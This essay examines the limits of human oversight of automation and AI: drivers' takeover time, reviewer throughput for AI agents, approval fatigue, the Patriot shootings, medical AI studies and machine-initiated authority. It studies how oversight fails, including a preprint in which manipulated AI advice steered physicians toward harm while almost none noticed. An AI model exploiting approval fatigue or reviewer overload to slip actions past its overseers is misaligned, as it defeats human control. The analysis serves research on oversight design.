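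Liang and colleagues define the "takeover buffer" as the time left after the driver has taken over. With a seven-second time budget, a driver who takes 2.7 seconds has a buffer of 4.3 seconds in which to brake or change lanes. A driver who takes nine seconds has a buffer of minus two seconds, so the car reaches its limit with nobody ready to drive it. Liang and colleagues want the buffer to be small but positive, because drivers may mistake a request that comes much too early for a false alarm. They would prefer cars to adapt the time budget to the driver and the situation. This would help a driver absorbed in a game as the car approaches known roadworks, but the car cannot give ten seconds' notice of a tyre that falls off a lorry 60 metres ahead.

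### Too little time, or too many decisions

The driver facing that tyre has reached a latency limit, because a single decision is due sooner than a person can make it. Where this limit lies depends on what counts as making the decision. A person can brake in about a second when a familiar signal calls for it, but may need ten seconds or more to understand an unfamiliar scene. If the time available falls between the two, a driver may well act in time without knowing whether the action is right.

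Work can also outrun people when no single decision is urgent. At a throughput limit, a person could review each decision properly, but there are too many for the reviewers available. Suppose that a company runs 50 AI agents, that each takes 20 actions an hour, and that a person needs two minutes to review an action. (These figures are invented.) The review then takes

50 × 20 × 2 minutes = 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, for every hour the agents work.

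One person could check 30 of the 1,000 actions in an hour, so checking them all would take at least 34 people working without a break. A person checking all of them alone would have 3.6 seconds for each, less than a second more than the average driver takes to start braking or steering. That leaves hardly any time to find out what an action does before approving it.

The reviewer could instead make the agents wait for approval. But if the agents carry on with other tasks, the queue grows by 970 actions an hour, and an action that joins it at the end of the first hour waits more than 32 hours for review. The limit is still throughput, because each decision takes only two minutes, but anything due the same day will be late.

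An overseer may need more than two minutes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists what they would have to follow, including the agent's written reasoning, its plans, the software tools it chooses, the instructions it gives them, its exchanges with other components, and its outputs. All this appears quickly and in several places, and some of it may change or disappear before anyone has read it. To judge one action, the overseer may have to reconstruct the ten that led to it.

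### Which remedies help

A remedy for one of these limits may do nothing for the other.

| Remedy | What it improves | Latency limit | Throughput limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts by sound or vibration | Noticing | Helps if people have seconds | Little effect |
| Clearer displays | Understanding | Helps if people have seconds | Helps, because each review is shorter |
| Training and practice | Understanding, deciding and acting | Helps if people have seconds | Helps, because each review is shorter |
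| Earlier detection | Time available | Helps if there is something to detect | No effect |
| More reviewers | Number of decisions people can handle | No effect | Helps |

Alerts can greatly shorten the time people take to respond. Drivers who heard or felt a takeover request responded about 1.4 seconds sooner than those who could only see it, according to Zhang and colleagues, although this result rests on five or fewer studies. At 30 metres a second, a car travels 42 metres in that time. But people come to depend on alerts, which can make them slower to notice a problem when an alert fails. Inagaki describes an experiment in which 20 students used a cruise control that could brake only gently. For several trials, an alert sounded whenever the car ahead braked too hard for the system to handle. When the alert then failed to sound, the students responded significantly late.

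Drivers were a second faster at their second takeover, but practice may explain only part of the improvement. Some of it may have come from knowing that another request was likely, and a driver who has not had one for six months would lose that advantage.

When the limit is throughput, shorter reviews and extra staff both increase how much people can review. If a clearer display cut each review of the 50 agents from two minutes to one, the company would need 17 people instead of 34, and could decide whether the work is worth their wages. A second person in the car would not help the driver, because the driver's foot would not move any faster.

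Most research on people who supervise automation focuses on supporting them. Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation*, sorted the recommendations in influential studies into six groups. About 70 per cent or more of the studies recommended designs that support the supervisor's thinking or make better use of information from the surroundings. Around half recommended training, selection or rewards, and a similar share recommended that people supervise less of the time. Fewer than 5 per cent recommended eliminating the supervising role.

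Support of this kind makes sense when the supervisor has at least a few seconds. It doesn't help when a decision is due in milliseconds, as many are in electronic markets. Even with the fastest values in the Model Human Processor, a person needs about a tenth of a second to press a key in response to a signal. If a decision is due in ten milliseconds, a better display or more people watching it cannot help, because the perceptual cycle alone takes at least 50 milliseconds and nobody will have registered the signal in time.

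## What happens when a person has a veto but too little time to use it?

According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, a clinician's judgement can protect patients from a faulty AI system only if the clinician knows the system, has time to assess its output, has the authority to challenge it and can intervene in practice. At level 6 of the ten-level scale, where the computer acts unless somebody stops it, the veto gives a person the authority to intervene, but the person may lack the knowledge, time and practical ability to do so.

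One rough way to combine these conditions is to multiply them. The chance that a person stops a wrong action is

chance of finishing the check in time × chance of recognising the error × chance of managing to stop it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a reviewer finishes half of the checks in time, recognises half of the errors in those, and stops every error they recognise. The reviewer then stops a quarter of all the errors. Unlimited time would raise that only to half, because the remaining errors look right to the reviewer.

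Too little time lowers the first term. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, mostly lowers the second. These causes are hard to tell apart in practice, because someone who trusts a machine may start checking late and then run out of time.

### The task left to the operator

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Designers automate a process because a computer can control it better than a person, then leave a person to check that the computer is working. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, takes two difficulties from her work. The first is that the person must know what correct behaviour looks like, which requires a good deal of expertise. The second is that if designers can specify that behaviour completely, a computer will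 carry it out faster and more reliably, so the person is useful mainly when something unforeseen happens, and by then may not have practised the task for months.

Bainbridge suspected that early automated plants were "riding on the skills" of operators who had once run them by hand. Later operators would never have had that experience. Simulator practice helps, but instructors can't rehearse faults that nobody has thought of.

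Hawley and colleagues cite research showing that even highly motivated people struggle to pay attention to a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Designers have tried to keep operators alert by making them write a log, but operators can fill it in without thinking about what the entries mean.

Automation can also use up the time a person has to intervene before that person knows anything is wrong. A controller that compensates for a developing fault keeps the readings steady, so the operator sees nothing unusual until it can no longer compensate. This is roughly what happened to the China Airlines crew whose autopilot made up for a failed engine until it reached its limits. The crew had plenty of time to respond to the fault, but most of it had passed before they noticed. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to give an unmistakable signal when they were drifting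 towards failure.

Better automation makes this harder. According to Hawley and colleagues, Ericka Rovira and others found that the more reliable automation is, the worse people perform when it fails. Reliable automation can still be safer overall. Suppose a machine makes ten errors in 1,000 decisions and its supervisor catches half of them, so five get through. If a better machine makes one error in 1,000 and its less attentive supervisor catches only a tenth of such errors, an average of 0.9 errors get through. The second arrangement is much safer, but nearly all of the safety comes from the machine, and it would be a serious mistake to count on the supervisor to catch half of the remaining errors.

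### Drivers who wait for the machine

The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill in people who watch automation. When something goes wrong, they take longer to notice it and then to choose the right action, and both delays use up the time available for a veto.

Inagaki's experiment with 20 students, in which an alert failed to sound, shows how trust can create a shortage of time. Their cruise control could slow the car by no more than 2.5 metres per second every second, so they had to brake for themselves if the car in front slowed much faster, at 6 for example. Each student went through 17 trials:

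| Trials | What the driver had to go on |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Only the sight of the car ahead |
| 4–10 | An alert as soon as the car ahead braked hard |
| 11 | Only the sight of the car ahead, because the alert failed |

The students responded late in trial 11 because they waited for an alert that did not come. The missing alert did not itself reduce the time they had to respond, but waiting for it used up part of that time, even though they had the same kind of evidence as in trial 3. Inagaki doesn't say how many seconds they lost, so it is impossible to judge how many real drivers would have crashed.

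In an experiment at Volvo Cars, almost 30 per cent of participants let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. The others did not, so most people evidently had enough time to intervene. Some of those who crashed may have been too slow, but the column treats the result as a case of automation bias. Its other examples include drivers who followed satellite navigation into rivers and students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency.

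### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Patriot uses radar to find aircraft and missiles, classifies them by computer and fires missiles to destroy them. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked with the system for more than 35 years, describes the shootings in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) and distinguishes two modes. In semi-automatic mode, which corresponds to level 5 of the ten-level scale, Patriot does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, which corresponds to level 6, it fires unless an operator halts it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

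An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in crowded airspace where its software can more easily mistake one object for another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Hawley thought this was right, because the software could not handle ambiguous cases reliably and gave operators few chances to influence what it did.

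In the Gulf War of 1991, crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles. They had to, because the steps of such an interception are too complex and too fast for a person to take part in directly. Hawley complains that the Army was too pleased with the result and began to rely on the automatic mode generally after the war. He warned against this in 1992 but, by his own account, had no effect.

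#### The Tornado

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to base. The Patriot computer had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, so the Patriot crew believed a missile was coming to destroy their post. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, they acted on the computer's recommendation and fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

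How long the crew had is uncertain. A blog post, flyingpenguin's *Hegseth Bans AI Safety, Three F-15E Shot Down by Friendly Fire*, gives about 60 seconds. The public version of the official inquiry summarised by the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, gives no figure. The blog post also says that the battery had only just arrived and lacked full communications, and that a power failure had disabled the Tornado's identification equipment without the pilots knowing.

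If the crew had about 60 seconds, they had far more time than they needed to press a button, but they may have had too little to find out what the object was. The Defense Science Board found that the equipment for telling friend from foe had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Links between air-defence systems were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone", able to consult only its battalion headquarters, sometimes over a poor connection. A crew that doubted the computer had few ways to check it, and another minute would have helped only if someone could have supplied better information in that time.

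#### The F-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before the system fired, so they had crews put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it would not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Then electromagnetic interference made the radar show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The missile destroyed a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

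The commanders' remedy was sensible in principle. It turned a veto into something closer to consent, since nothing would happen unless someone acted. But the order that signalled consent also had an ordinary meaning, and the director gave consent without realising it. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot in the heat of the moment. Time pressure may explain the forgetting. The confusion about modes resembles that of the Asiana pilots, who did not notice that their autothrottle had stopped controlling the aircraft's speed.

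An operator could still have aborted the missile after launch. An Army board of inquiry concluded that the director had enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight. The evidence may have been there for an investigator to find later, but the director would have had to notice it, understand it and order an abort while the missile was in flight.

#### Training, software and the number of friendly aircraft

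The Defense Science Board describes the operating procedure as largely automatic and says that the Army trained operators to trust the software. Hawley agrees that the crews did what they had been trained to do. He thinks the Army trusted the machine naively and did not recognise that supervising it was a different job from operating it. A general responsible for air defence wrote to ask the laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley later wrote, in a passage that Breaking Defense quotes, that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

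Trusting the software might have been reasonable under a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose, to use an invented rate, that the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000. It would then have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong. Two of Patriot's 11 actual engagements were of friendly aircraft. The software could identify almost every aircraft correctly, and a crew would still need to doubt it whenever it recommended firing.

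But crews could not simply have held fire whenever they were unsure. The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It judged eight of the nine interceptions successful and the ninth probably so, and the incoming missiles did no damage to allied forces. To address the shootings, the board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training. This makes more sense for aircraft than for ballistic missiles, where a person may have no time to use the extra control.

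*Machine Failing* (2024) instead blames the malfunction on a disconnect between Army users and software contractors during Patriot's development, and argues that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented it. The two accounts seem to me less opposed than that suggests, because poor development can explain why the machine needed stopping, while poor training can explain why nobody stopped it. The Defense Science Board warns that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes, so apportioning blame between development and training would be rash.

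### Deadlines that people choose

Defenders cannot change the deadline set by a missile in flight. But when armies use AI to find targets for attack, the pace may depend largely on how quickly commanders want to strike. According to the column about the Volvo experiment, a system can leave every final decision to a person and still greatly increase the number of potential targets. It can also shorten the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, from hours to minutes or even seconds.

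A commander may have a good reason to hurry if a target could move. But if the target will still be there tomorrow, a review that lasts only seconds means there are too many proposed attacks for the available reviewers, and the commander could add reviewers or approve fewer attacks. A rule requiring a human decision does not necessarily specify how long that decision must take, and a reviewer who has time only to confirm the computer's answer adds little to it.

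Something similar can happen in an office. The same column says Amazon has reportedly required senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. This lets experts make the decision, but it also means a small group must review the output of many people and their software. An eight-month study at an American technology company found that generative AI brought a surge in productivity, but also fatigue, burnout and weaker decision-making.

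### Errors that get through when there is plenty of time

People may miss a machine's mistakes even when they can work at their own pace, in which case lack of time is not the whole problem. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 participants to classify recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system. Participants could replay each recording as often as they liked. The researchers call the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students.

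The researchers told participants that the system had been 96 per cent accurate in earlier tests. They made its advice worse over four blocks of ten recordings. It was right 90 per cent of the time in the first block, 60 per cent in the second, 50 per cent in the third and never in the fourth.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. The advice in the last block was always wrong, so participants overrode it 58 per cent of the time and followed it the other 42 per cent, even though they had no time limit.

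Half of them had to give their own answer before seeing the advice, so the researchers could measure their unaided accuracy. It did not decline significantly over the four blocks. From the second block on, the AI's advice made people's judgement worse than it was unaided.

Oversight did not improve scores in the first block either. Anyone who had accepted every recommendation would have scored 90 per cent, about nine points more than the participants did. Participants rejected good advice when the system was working and accepted bad advice when it was not. We would expect both errors from people who cannot tell good advice from bad, and extra time does not give them a way to do so.

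Afterwards, only six of the 48 people mentioned the decline without prompting, though when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed it. In the group that judged first, people's confidence in their own diagnoses dropped sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96 per cent led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

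The experiment has limits. Participants had no patient to examine and no other clinical information, and real systems seldom collapse within 40 cases. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong, and they say they cannot fully separate the effect of this mismatch from that of the bad advice. But the unaided answers were based on the same mismatched material and did not get significantly worse, which suggests the advice was the main cause.

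A larger experiment found even more deference. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, in which 225 physicians read neurological intensive care cases with AI advice attached. Physicians made a harmful decision 49.4 per cent of the time when the researchers had steered the advice towards a harmful choice, and 2 per cent of the time when the advice was sound. Only two of the 225 detected the manipulation. Deliberately misleading advice is probably harder to spot than an ordinary malfunction, so the result is better evidence about sabotage than about everyday errors.

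Neither experiment shows how a deadline would affect oversight. Schlicker and colleagues plausibly expect time pressure, tiredness and competing demands to make oversight harder in a hospital, but they did not test this. Their results do show that a hospital could give its doctors all the time they wanted and still not have a dependable check on the machine.

### Approving what AI agents do

An AI agent may ask the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. The user is supposed to judge whether the step is safe, but also wants the job finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough requests.

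Formally, this is level 5, because the agent does nothing until the user approves. The user has no set deadline but wants to get on with the work, and each careful check delays it, though most checks find nothing. Experienced programmers save time with shortcuts. Some trust the agent to follow its plan, or assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts are reasonable when the agent behaves normally, but they fail when it departs from its plan or when the tests do not cover a mistake, which are the cases the approval step is meant to catch.

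To detect rubber-stamping, somebody has to know which requests were bad and count how many of those the user stopped. The approval rate isn't enough, because a very high rate may only mean that most requests are harmless. If 98 of 100 requests are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 98 and a reviewer who never reads anything approves 100. Schlicker and colleagues could count how many errors users caught because they had planted the errors. A company could do the same by slipping a few harmless test requests, made to look dangerous, into its employees' work.

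*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that the damage builds up. People who delegate more of a task get less practice at it, so they become worse at judging whether the agent has done it well. This is Bainbridge's irony applied to office work. Someone who relies on an agent from the start may never learn the task at all. Developers also train AI models on people's responses, so careless approvals could teach later models that the approved behaviour was good. The position paper draws on other people's studies, and much of the evidence on agents is still early or self-reported. Its claims about long-term loss of skill are therefore less secure than the observation that people tire of approving things.

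### How far better design helps

These people may have failed partly because they had poor tools. The Patriot crews had bad displays and little information. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. If a bad interface makes the bias worse, a good one should reduce it. The paper also finds that different design philosophies carry different risks, and that none is necessarily perfect.

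Some changes do help. Hawley and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which adaptive automation produced better performance than a fixed division of the work. They also recommend training people to do the task by hand before they learn to supervise the machine, so they have some basis for judging it. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally for a similar reason.

Other changes have replaced one problem with another. The alert in Inagaki's experiment worked well for seven trials, but the students responded late in the next one because they had learned to depend on it. Putting the Patriot launchers on standby added a human decision, but the officer made that decision unintentionally.

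In the study by Schlicker and colleagues, there is no sign that asking people to judge for themselves before they see the machine's answer, a technique called cognitive forcing, helped as they had predicted. The technique is meant to counter automation bias more directly, because people who have already formed an opinion should treat the advice as a reason to reconsider and not as a starting point. In the last block, participants who judged first got 52 per cent right after seeing the advice, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the advice first. Those who judged first had formed a sound opinion and then gave it up. With 24 people in each group and wide differences between them, I would not conclude that judging first does harm.

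It might work better with training, or for other kinds of decision, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest trying both. They also suggest that the system show how uncertain it is, and that hospitals and developers monitor its results across thousands of patients, because an individual doctor sees too few cases to spot a gradual decline. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* makes similar proposals for agents, including building in pauses at important steps, rotating the human checkers and training them to recognise their own fatigue.

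Most of these remedies for misplaced trust take time. Judging before seeing the computer's answer means making the decision twice, and a deliberate pause adds a delay. The usual remedies for a shortage of time, such as having the computer recommend a single action or summarise the evidence, give people less to check and more to take on trust. A doctor listening to a heart can work more slowly to judge independently, but a driver two seconds from an obstacle can't. A Patriot crew with a minute to spare might manage a few seconds of independent judgement, if they had anything to base it on.

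## Should a machine be allowed to take over without asking?

When a driver has too little time to use a veto, the car's computer may still have enough time to brake. Braking without waiting for an instruction is an example of machine-initiated trading of authority, in which the machine's software determines when it takes over a function. The driver gets the brakes back a few seconds later, but is not in command until then.

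Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, accept that letting a machine take over without asking conflicts with Billings's rule that the human must be in command. They argue that doing so may still be "indispensable even in the framework of human-centered automation" when safety is a major factor.

Inagaki and Sheridan start from two mistakes that a driver can make. One is failing to do something necessary, such as braking when the car ahead slows sharply. The other is doing something inappropriate, such as moving into a lane where a faster car is coming up from behind. In both cases the computer could either warn the driver or act. They think it almost obvious that a computer that never made mistakes should be free to act, because people ignore some warnings and need time to respond to the rest. They therefore work out what happens when the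 computer can be wrong.

### When the driver has not braked

The computer in their model first classifies the traffic situation as unsafe ("U") or safe ("S"). If it classifies the situation as unsafe, it then checks whether the driver is acting ("A"), which here means braking, or not acting ("NA"). It intervenes only if the results are "U" and "NA". Letters in quotation marks stand for the computer's classifications, and letters without them stand for the actual states. P("U"|U) is therefore the probability that it classifies an unsafe situation as unsafe, and P("U"|S) is the probability that it classifies a safe situation as unsafe.

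| Situation | Driver | What the computer should do | Result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Not braking | Intervene | Probably an accident |
| Unsafe | Braking | Leave the driver alone | A redundant warning, or harder braking than the driver expected |
| Safe | Not braking | Leave the driver alone | A false warning, or an emergency stop for no reason |

Suppose that the situation is unsafe and the driver is not braking. A warning prevents the accident only if the computer recognises the danger, notices that the driver is not braking, and gets the driver to initiate an action (IA) in time. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the two checks fail independently of each other, so the probabilities multiply:

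P(warning prevents the accident) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning).

If the car brakes by itself, the driver's response no longer matters and the last factor disappears:

P(braking prevents the accident) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA).

When the situation is safe and the driver is quite rightly not braking, the computer intervenes wrongly if it misreads the traffic and reads the driver correctly:

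P(wrong intervention) = P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA).

This probability is the same whether the computer warns or brakes. A false warning is annoying and may lead the driver to distrust the system, but a false emergency stop may cause the car behind to hit this one. The remaining mistake, in which the computer fails to detect that the driver is already braking, should be rare because a car can easily sense when its brakes are on.

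### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that the computer recognises 98 per cent of unsafe situations, notices 99 per cent of the time that a driver is not braking, and that drivers respond in time to 70 per cent of warnings. Then

warning: 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.7 = 0.68

automatic braking: 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.97.

In the model, warnings prevent 68 per cent of the accidents and automatic braking prevents 97 per cent. Different inputs would change the gap but could not put warnings ahead, because the two formulas are identical except for a factor that cannot be greater than one. Inagaki and Sheridan's central result therefore follows from how they set up the problem, and would hold whatever drivers were like.

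Both percentages apply only to moments when there is danger and the driver is not braking. Most of the time there is no danger, and the computer can make a mistake then too. Suppose that one moment in 100,000 is unsafe, that the driver is never already braking, and that the computer mistakes one safe moment in 1,000 for an unsafe one. This is what happens on average in 100,000 moments:

| | Warning | Automatic braking |
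|---|---|---|
| Accidents that would happen without help | 1 | 1 |
| Accidents prevented | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Wrong interventions | 99 | 99 |

The car brakes wrongly about 102 times for each accident it prevents, although the computer classifies 99.9 per cent of safe moments correctly. Replacing the warning with automatic braking prevents a further 0.29 accidents, but it also turns 99 false warnings into 99 false emergency stops. The change reduces the total harm only if

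99 × extra harm of a wrong braking < 0.29 × harm of an accident,

which means that a wrong braking must do less than about 1/340 as much harm as an accident, over and above the harm of a wrong warning. The general condition is

extra harm of a wrong braking ÷ harm of an accident < odds that a moment is unsafe × P("U"|U) ÷ P("U"|S) × (1 − P(IA|warning)).

The limit of 1/340 changes a great deal with the assumptions:

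| Change to the example | Wrong brakings per accident prevented | Most that a wrong braking may cost, as a share of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 102 | 1/340 |
| Drivers respond in time to 95 per cent of warnings | 102 | 1/2,040 |
| Drivers never respond in time | 102 | 1/102 |
| Drivers are already braking in nine out of ten unsafe moments | 1,020 | 1/3,400 |
| The computer misreads only one safe moment in 100,000 | 1 | 1/3.4 |

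The case for automatic braking is stronger when no driver could respond to a warning in time. But in this example, a lower rate of false alarms strengthens it far more. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that the computer could reduce false alarms by collecting information until the last possible moment. That would leave a driver less time to respond to a warning, but an automatic brake can wait longer because it doesn't need a person to react.

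Inagaki and Sheridan discuss the harm of false alarms, but they do not weigh it against the accidents prevented or consider how rare danger is. So "indispensable" is right only in the sense that, if a driver is not going to respond to a warning, only the machine can prevent the accident. That does not mean every car able to brake for itself should be allowed to. A designer would also need to know how often the car would brake unnecessarily and how much harm that would do.

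### When the driver is about to do the wrong thing

In the lane-change case, the computer makes its checks in the opposite order. It first works out whether the driver is about to change lanes, for instance from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checks whether the other lane is safe. If the lane is not safe, the system can warn the driver or intervene in one of two ways. *Soft protection* makes the steering wheel stiffer, but the driver can overcome the resistance by pushing harder. *Hard protection* ignores the driver's steering for a while, and the driver cannot override it.

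The chance of preventing a collision is P("A"|A) × P("U"|U), multiplied by the chance that the driver gives up the lane change. With hard protection, the driver has no choice and this last factor is one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the computer recognises 90 per cent of intended lane changes and 98 per cent of dangerous ones, and that drivers give way to 70 per cent of warnings and 85 per cent of stiff steering wheels:

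| Response | Collisions prevented | If the lane was actually clear |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 62 per cent | The driver hears a pointless warning |
| Soft protection | 75 per cent | The driver has to push harder |
| Hard protection | 88 per cent | The driver cannot change lanes |

As with braking, hard protection prevents the most collisions regardless of the figures. The computer is equally likely to intervene wrongly with all three, but a mistake matters most with hard protection because the driver can do nothing about it.

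Mistakes are also more likely here than with braking. A car can detect whether its brakes are on, but it has to infer what a driver intends, and drivers sometimes look in a mirror without meaning to change lanes. Drivers also disagree about how large a gap they need, so no single threshold will suit them all. Inagaki and Sheridan expect engineers to prefer false alarms to missed dangers. Some of these mistakes do no harm. If the wheel stiffens silently while the driver is going straight, the driver may never notice, whereas an unnecessary warning is always noticeable.

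Inagaki and two colleagues compared warnings with automatic action in a driving simulator whose computer made no errors. Warnings prevented fewer accidents because drivers sometimes disregarded them. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking, but they did not fully accept hard protection, which blocked a lane change, even though it was safer than a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want.

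Drivers resisted even a computer that was always right, and they would have better reason to resist one that sometimes blocked a safe lane change. Their acceptance of automatic braking is less informative, because none of them had experienced an emergency stop on an empty road.

Inagaki and Sheridan's solution is to let the driver take authority back from the machine, as soft protection does. This works well for steering, because a driver who is already turning the wheel need only push harder, but less well for emergency braking. In *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, Inagaki (2011) considers it unrealistic to expect a driver to notice that the car is braking wrongly, decide what to do and intervene within a few seconds. A brake override may be a safeguard in a slow traffic jam, but it would be of little use in an emergency.

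### An engine failure on the runway

Whether a person or a machine should have authority can change within seconds. Suppose an engine fails while an airliner is accelerating for take-off. Under the standard rule, the pilot should abandon the take-off if the aircraft is below a speed known as V1, but continue if it has reached V1, because there may not be enough runway left to stop.

In analysing this decision, Inagaki assumed that the engine-failure alert may be false and that the pilot may misjudge it or hesitate. A hesitant pilot either trusts the alert and assumes that the engine has failed, or distrusts it and assumes that the engine works. Inagaki compared the expected loss under each of these policies with the loss if an automated system decided. He counted three kinds of mistake as losses: taking off when the pilot should have stopped, which means dumping fuel and making an emergency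 landing; stopping unnecessarily; and trying to stop too late and running off the end of the runway.

| When the alert comes | Who can start to stop before V1 | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | The pilot or the automation | The pilot |
| Shortly before V1 | The automation, or a pilot who does not hesitate | It depends |
| Almost at V1 | Only the automation | It depends |
| Even closer to V1 | Neither | The automation |

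V1 is the speed above which a plane can no longer safely abandon its take-off. Far below V1, the pilot should have authority, even though pilots can be slow or mistaken, presumably because there is time to recognise a false alert. Above V1, the automation would continue the take-off, but a pilot might still try to stop.

Just before V1, the takeoff decision speed, only the automation can start stopping the aircraft in time. Its faster reaction does not by itself justify letting it act without asking, because its expected loss may still be higher than the pilot's. A likely reason is that a quick response to a false alert causes an unnecessary stop at high speed.

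Inagaki also found a way for the pilot to keep authority throughout. In his mathematical model, the pilot and the automation have equal expected losses in the last case if the cockpit display gives a direct instruction, "Go" or "Abort", instead of only reporting an engine failure. He and his colleagues then tested this display in a flight simulator. It helped people decide correctly, but some aircraft still ran off the runway when people had full authority. None did when the computer could take over and continue the take-off.

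### Acting and announcing at the same time

If a computer takes over during take-off, the pilot needs to know at once. Inagaki and his colleagues introduced level 6.5 on the scale of automation for emergencies like this. At this level, the computer announces an action and immediately carries it out. The person loses the veto available at level 6, but is less likely to be surprised than if the computer reported the action only afterwards.

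A veto uses up time. If a car travelling at 30 metres a second waits two seconds for the driver to object, it covers 60 metres before it brakes. Inagaki reports a computer simulation of a car whose cruise control cannot brake hard enough when the car ahead suddenly slows down. He compared three designs:

- At level 4, the system tells the driver to brake.
- At level 6, it tells the driver to brake, then brakes by itself if the driver does not respond within a set time.
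- At level 6.5, it sounds the alert and brakes at the same moment.

The simulated drivers became less vigilant during long, uneventful journeys and needed time to understand what was happening when the alert came. They had significantly more accidents at level 4 than at either other level. The result depends on how the researchers modelled inattention, so it is better evidence that automatic braking helps inattentive drivers than of how many accidents it would prevent on real roads.

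A machine can also hand a task back to a person who has not asked for it. Inagaki imagines a car that keeps itself in its lane, detects that the driver has not steered for some time, and returns the steering to make the driver more attentive. If the car announces this only after it has stopped steering, the driver may not be ready. If it announces nothing, the driver may believe the car is still steering until it drifts towards the edge of the lane. Even announcing the change as it happens would be too late, because a drowsy driver needs time to take over. Immediate action makes sense when a machine takes over a task that a person cannot do in time, but not when it hands back a task that the person is not ready for.

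### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with a crew of two collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. Everyone on board died. Both aircraft had TCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend but leaves the flying to them. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigation bureau, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders:

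| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The air traffic controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev starts to descend |
| 34 | The Boeing's pilot switches off the autopilot and descends |
| 29 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew again to descend |
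| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report their descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the TCAS command to climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew kept descending.

The collision is a strong argument for following the machine. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed at a safe distance if both crews had followed their first advisories accurately. The two TCAS units had coordinated these advisories, and the controller knew nothing about them. The pilots could not have found a better answer by looking outside, because the aircraft were approaching each other at about 365 metres a second in the dark.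 The BFU accepts that in principle the pilot should have the final decision, but adds that the pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

The controller was also in a poor position to help. He was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert on his radar without his knowledge. It had also cut his direct telephone lines, so controllers in Karlsruhe, who had received an alert about two minutes before the collision, tried eleven times to call him and could not get through. He gave his first instruction to the Tupolev at least a minute too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart.

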